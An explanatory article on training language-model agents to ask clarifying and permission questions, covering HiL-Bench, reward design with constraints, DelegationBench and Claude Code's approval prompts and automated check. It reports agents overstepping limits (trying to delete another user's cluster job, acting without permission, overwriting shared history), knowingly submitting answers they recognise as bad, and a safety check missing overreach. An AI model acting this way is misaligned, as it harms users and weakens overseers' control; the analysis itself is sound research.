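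In this model, a higher adherence level never lowers the best achievable reward, because the machine can always adjust its advice. That holds only if the machine has been given, or has learned, an accurate model of what its advice leads to. Otherwise, people who follow the advice too readily repeat its mistakes. Suppose the shop's agent attaches a suggestion to each of the 10 risky requests, and staff adopt it 90% of the time. Staff would be right every time on their own, but the suggestions are wrong 40% of the time, so staff get 36% of the requests wrong. Escalating all 10 then prevents 0.4 errors instead of 4. At five minutes per request, preventing one error takes 125 minutes of staff time, which is more than the 50 minutes the shop loses to an error. If staff decide before they see the suggestion, preventing one error takes 12.5 minutes.

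## Training language-model agents to ask

A language-model agent often needs only one fact from a person and can do the rest of the task itself. Suppose a customer asks a shop's agent to send a replacement to "my new address", and the account lists two addresses added that week. The agent can ask which one the customer means, or pick one and be right half the time.

Training on task success alone gives the agent little reason to ask. If the instructions in its training tasks are complete, asking uses up a step and never raises the reward, so the agent learns to ask less. When a fact is missing, a lucky guess earns the same reward as asking. An agent that guesses the address earns full reward about half the time, and each success makes guessing more likely. Asking would earn more on average, but the agent can learn this only if it sometimes asks during training.

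### Hidden gaps in coding and database tasks

In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents notice that they need to ask. They took 150 programming tasks and 150 database tasks from existing benchmarks and created three to five gaps in each, 1,131 in total. A necessary fact is missing in 42% of the gaps, the request is ambiguous in 36%, and the instructions contradict each other in 22%. One task asks for the number of "quick pit stops" in a motor-racing database without defining "quick". Reviewers rejected any gap that an agent could fill by searching or guessing, and models had to fail at least 95% of the time without help.

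The agent can send a question to a tool called ask_human, which uses a fixed language model to compare the question with a list of the task's gaps. If the question targets one of them, the tool returns the missing fact. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". The tool is stricter than most colleagues would be, because it treats very broad questions as irrelevant and answers only one part of a question about several gaps.

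Most gaps become visible only while the agent is working. Claude Opus 4.6 found just over 60% of the gaps when it could look at the database, but 11% when it had only the task description and the tool.

The benchmark's main measure, Ask-F1, combines two shares. *Precision* is the share of questions that target a gap, and *recall* is the share of gaps that the agent resolves by asking:

$$\text{Ask-F1}=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

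Suppose an agent asks 50 questions about a task with five gaps and resolves four of the gaps. Its recall is 80%, but its precision is 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / 0.88 = 14.5%. If it had resolved the same four gaps with five questions, its Ask-F1 would have been 80%.

The formula also sets a threshold for when to ask. If every useful question resolves a different gap, one more question raises the expected score when its chance of being useful is more than half the current score. This threshold is 7% for the agent with 50 questions and 40% for the agent with five. An agent trained to maximise Ask-F1 would therefore become more selective as its score rose, even if the value of the person's time stayed the same.

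### How different models fail

The table gives Elfeki and colleagues' figures for the share of tasks that each model solved in at least one of three attempts. Some figures differ by up to five percentage points in another version of the paper.

| Model | Database, all facts given | Database, may ask | Coding, all facts given | Coding, may ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
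| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

The drop comes partly from the benchmark's design, because an agent that misses one gap fails the whole task. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps in database tasks. If an agent had an independent 61% chance of finding each of four gaps, it would find all four in 14% of attempts. Given three attempts per task, it would find all four at least once on 36% of tasks, which is close to Claude's actual result.

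The two GPT models asked too few questions. They averaged between 1.0 and 1.8 per task, although each task had nearly four gaps on average. They found between 14% and 27% of the gaps, and slightly more than half of their questions were useful. Instead of asking, they usually went ahead on a wrong belief. In one database task, GPT-5.4 used a column that the documentation described as nonexistent.

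Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 6.6 questions per database task and found 59% of the gaps, but only 36% of its questions were useful. On coding tasks, it asked far fewer questions and found 36% of the gaps. Claude found slightly more of the gaps than Gemini on database tasks, where 54% of its questions were useful, compared with only 26% on coding tasks.

Elfeki and colleagues also describe Claude as unusually likely to recognise that it was stuck and submit an answer anyway. Without a tool for asking questions, Claude knowingly submitted a bad answer in 45% of the failures in which it pursued the wrong goal or ignored evidence, compared with about 20% for the other models. With the tool, the shares ranged from 29% to 40%, and Claude's was still the highest. These shares are based on only 15 to 35 failures per model, so small differences mean little.

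Newer models do much better. On the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, as of 5 December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 scored 80%, Claude Fable 5.2 77% and Grok 4.7 76%, compared with 38% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4% for GPT-5.3 Codex. These appear to be shares of tasks solved within three attempts. The paper gives Opus 4.6 only 24% across both kinds of task, so the leaderboard scores can be compared with each other but not with the paper's.

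Models can rarely solve these tasks without asking, so the best ones must now be finding every gap in most of them. The scores don't show how many useless questions the models ask. Two-thirds of the tasks are public, so developers could have trained on them.

### Rewards for useful questions

Elfeki and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 32B, a smaller open model, to ask better questions. They trained one version on 120 database tasks and another on 120 coding tasks, and kept 30 tasks of each kind for testing. The agent received a reward of 0.3 for each question that targeted a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of a task, it also received a reward equal to the share of gaps it had found.

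| Test tasks | Ask-F1 before training | Ask-F1 after training on the other kind of task | Ask-F1 after training on the same kind | Tasks solved before | Tasks solved after training on the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | 18% | 30% | 46% | 11% | 24% |
| Coding | 4% | 12% | 21% | 1% | 7% |

Precision and recall both rose after training on the same kind of task, so the model did more than ask extra questions. The reward didn't depend on solving the task, which suggests that the model solved more tasks because it asked better questions. The evidence is thin, however, because the improvement in coding is only about two of 30 test tasks.

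Elfeki and colleagues interpret the transfer between kinds of task as evidence of a general skill at detecting uncertainty. But the untrained model almost never asked a useful question about code, so some of the improvement might have come from simply learning that questions can earn reward.

### The price hidden in the reward

Let $p$ be the chance that a question is useful. Counting only the reward for each question, asking pays if $0.3p>0.1(1-p)$, which means a chance above 25%. Finding a gap also raises the reward at the end. In a task with four gaps, each one adds another 0.25, so asking pays if

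$$0.55\,p>0.1\,(1-p),\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad p>\frac{0.1}{0.65}\approx 15\%.$$

The threshold is 14% with three gaps and 17% with five.

These weights set how much of the person's time a resolved gap is worth. They are equivalent to subtracting 0.1 for every question and adding 0.65 for a useful one, so the reward treats a resolved gap as worth 6.5 questions. If a question takes staff five minutes, that is about 33 minutes. The shop loses 50 minutes to a wrong decision, so it would want the agent to ask whenever a question had more than a 10% chance of preventing one. The paper does not base its weights on the time or money anyone loses to questions and wrong decisions, and a company that copied them would adopt this tradeoff without choosing it.

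The reward also differs from the goal of solving the task. An agent that asks no useless questions can earn at most 2.2 on a task with four gaps. It still earns 1.65 if it finds only three of them, although the task is then certain to fail.

Elfeki and colleagues set the final reward to zero if the agent finds no gaps, which they say prevents it from learning to avoid questions. The rule has no effect, because the share of gaps found is then already zero. The positive reward for useful questions is what encourages the agent to ask.

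This method requires a list of gaps for every training task, whereas *CIGAsk*, from *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), requires only the right answer. It uses a separate language model to calculate how likely the right answer is with and without the user's reply. This model stays fixed during training, so the reward for the same exchange doesn't drift as the agent changes. The reward for the question is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, with and without the reply. A reply that raises the probability from 10% to 40% gives a reward of $\log 4$, or about 1.4, and one that changes nothing gives zero. A second reward, which penalises the two kinds of error unequally, teaches the agent when to ask.

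### A limit on useless questions

The same task can be a CMDP. Let $G$ be the number of gaps the agent finds in a task and $U$ the number of useless questions it asks. The designer chooses a limit $d$, and training solves

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}[G]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}[U]\le d.$$

The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ is then the penalty for a useless question, relative to the value of filling one gap. Asking is worthwhile if $p>\lambda(1-p)$. The HiL-Bench reward with four gaps amounts to fixing $\lambda$ at 0.1/0.55, or about 0.18, but constrained training adjusts $\lambda$ until the agent meets the limit.

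Suppose an agent can think of 11 possible questions in a typical task with four gaps.

| Reason to ask | Questions | Chance that each is useful | Gaps found if it asks them all | Useless questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear sign of a gap | 3 | 80% | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Possible gap | 4 | 30% | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| Remote possibility | 4 | 10% | 0.4 | 3.6 |

With the fixed penalty, the agent asks the first seven questions. It finds 3.6 gaps on average, and 3.4 of its questions are useless. If the designer instead sets a limit of two useless questions, the agent asks the three clear ones and two of the four about possible gaps. It then finds 3.0 gaps on average. The multiplier settles at 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, which means that lowering the limit by one would make the agent miss about 0.43 more gaps.

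A limit can also allow too many questions. Suppose the agent learns to tell which of the four possible gaps are real. With a fixed penalty per question, it wastes only 0.6 questions per task. With the limit, it has 1.4 questions to spare and uses them on unlikely gaps, finding only 0.16 of a gap on average. The designer would need to lower the limit as the agent improved.

Two other changes would bring the problem closer to what a company wants. The objective could be the share of tasks solved, so that finding three gaps out of four earned nothing. The limit could cover all questions, because useful ones also take up a person's time and software can count questions without anyone judging which were useful. In Tang and colleagues' framework, multipliers are likewise the shadow prices of budgets for interacting with the user. The value of asking there includes the immediate effect on the user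 and the effect of the answer on later decisions.

### Training with a limit on all questions

In *Pareto-Dominant Clarification*, Rajput and Vogelstein (2026) trained the coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B this way, using PPO-Lagrangian with a limit on the average number of questions per task. The tasks were short Python problems whose descriptions were ambiguous, contradictory or cut off, and GPT-4o-mini played the user. The reward was the share of hidden tests that the finished program passed. Each question in a message counted separately, so the model could not get around the limit by combining questions.

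They tried seven limits, from zero to two questions, and trained two separate models at three of them. The table gives results on 417 new problems, where the software no longer enforced the limit.

| Limit during training | Questions per problem | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.86 | 69.0% |
| 0.5 | about 0.45 | 68.3% and 71.9% |
| 0.75 | 0.78 and 0.72 | 76.1% and 74.8% |
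| 1.0 | 0.86 and 1.07 | 77.8% and 76.4% |

With a limit of 0.75, both models asked fewer questions than the untrained model and wrote better programs. With a limit of 0.5, the model asked about half as many questions and did about as well as before. Limits of 1.5 and 2 brought no further gain, and the multiplier stayed close to zero.

The model did not meet the two tightest limits. With a limit of 0.25, it averaged 0.42 questions on the new problems, and with a limit of zero, it kept asking questions throughout the 80 rounds of training. Both trained models did worse than the untrained model. The training method may partly explain these failures. Each message began with a label that marked it as a question or an answer, and the PPO update left these labels out. Training therefore changed the choice between asking and answering only indirectly, by changing how the model wrote the rest of the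 message.

Much of the improvement came from better programming. With a limit of 1.0, the share of tests passed rose from 73.7% to 81.1% on problems where the model asked no questions, and from 67.8% to 77.4% where it asked one. These groups contain different problems before and after training, so the comparison is rough.

Some questions did improve with training. One task description broke off after "the sum of squared". The untrained model asked what to do with an empty list, while a trained one asked what the task was and learned that it had to round the numbers up first.

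Rajput and Vogelstein did not train a version with a fixed penalty per question, so the experiment doesn't show that a limit works better than a fixed penalty. They also rescaled reward and cost separately before combining them, as in Constrained GRPO, so the multiplier is not a number of tests per question. The study does show that a designer can directly set a moderate number of questions, although one of the two models with a limit of 1.0 exceeded it.

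### Asking for a fact and asking for permission

An agent may know every fact about an action and still need permission to take it. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tests this with 156 short scenarios in which a model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. In one, a user asks the agent to clean up generated files. The agent can reasonably move them to the Trash, but it might need approval to delete them permanently.

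Three computer-science students labelled the scenarios, and ten models judged them too. When most of the students would have stopped, GPT-5.6 Sol chose to act 55% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite 20%. These are not exact error rates, because the students agreed with each other only moderately. The students identified a missing fact in only eight scenarios, which is too few to rank the models on noticing missing facts or to show whether models that are good at this are also good at asking for permission.

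Training for one skill could even weaken the other. For example, if an agent in HiL-Bench asked "May I delete this table?", the tool would return "irrelevant question" and the agent would lose 0.1.

The two kinds of question also need different thresholds for asking. Suppose a request for permission is useful only when the user refuses. Users of Claude Code refuse about 3% of permission prompts, so an agent with HiL-Bench's threshold of 15% would never ask. But if answering a prompt takes one minute and an unwanted deletion wastes ten hours, asking saves time on average whenever the chance of refusal is above 0.17%. A CMDP can treat the two kinds separately by setting one limit on unapproved harmful actions and another on questions.

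A model's judgement of a proposed action is a poor guide to what it does when it has to act. Pochampally gave the models 48 of the scenarios as tasks with simulated tools, and all ten asked less often when acting than when judging. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, for example, asked the user in 47.5% of its judgements but only 4.2% of the tasks. The reason for the drop is unclear, because the tasks never mentioned permission and the models also had to work out the action themselves. Better answers about hypothetical actions may not carry over to tool use, so training should reward what an agent does with its tools.

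Models do much better with written rules. When a policy stated which actions needed approval, three models made the right choice in 97% to 100% of cases. The shop can therefore write down which payments need approval, or enforce the rule with an action mask. It can't list missing facts this way, because nobody knows in advance what a customer will leave out.

Some requests involve both problems. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked the agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computer cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. It didn't know which job the user meant, and a wrong guess could have destroyed someone else's work.

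How an agent words its question can affect whether it acts on the reply. When agents stopped to ask, Pochampally replied "Yes, go ahead with that action." The agents then acted after 97.5% of simple requests for permission, but after only 75% of questions that also asked for information. A "yes" to "Should I cancel job 4172, which you started this morning?" would both give permission and confirm who started the job.

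### Approval in deployed agents

Claude Code stops more often to offer a choice than to clarify a vague request. Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents*, which summarises Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, attributes 13% of Claude Code's stops to vague requests and 21% to the need for diagnostic information.

Anthropic reported that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and later put the figure at 97%. Many of the approved actions are harmless, but people also approve harmful ones. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites an experiment in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. They explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond the agent's instructions.

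Frequent prompts also make each one less effective. In the test with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic found that people blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An unnecessary request therefore takes time and weakens the check on later actions. Limiting approval requests is thus partly a safety measure, although even a 17% block rate is too low for the shop to rely on approval alone.

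Anthropic's automated check, which has replaced most of these prompts, has a related weakness. In an early evaluation, it blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.
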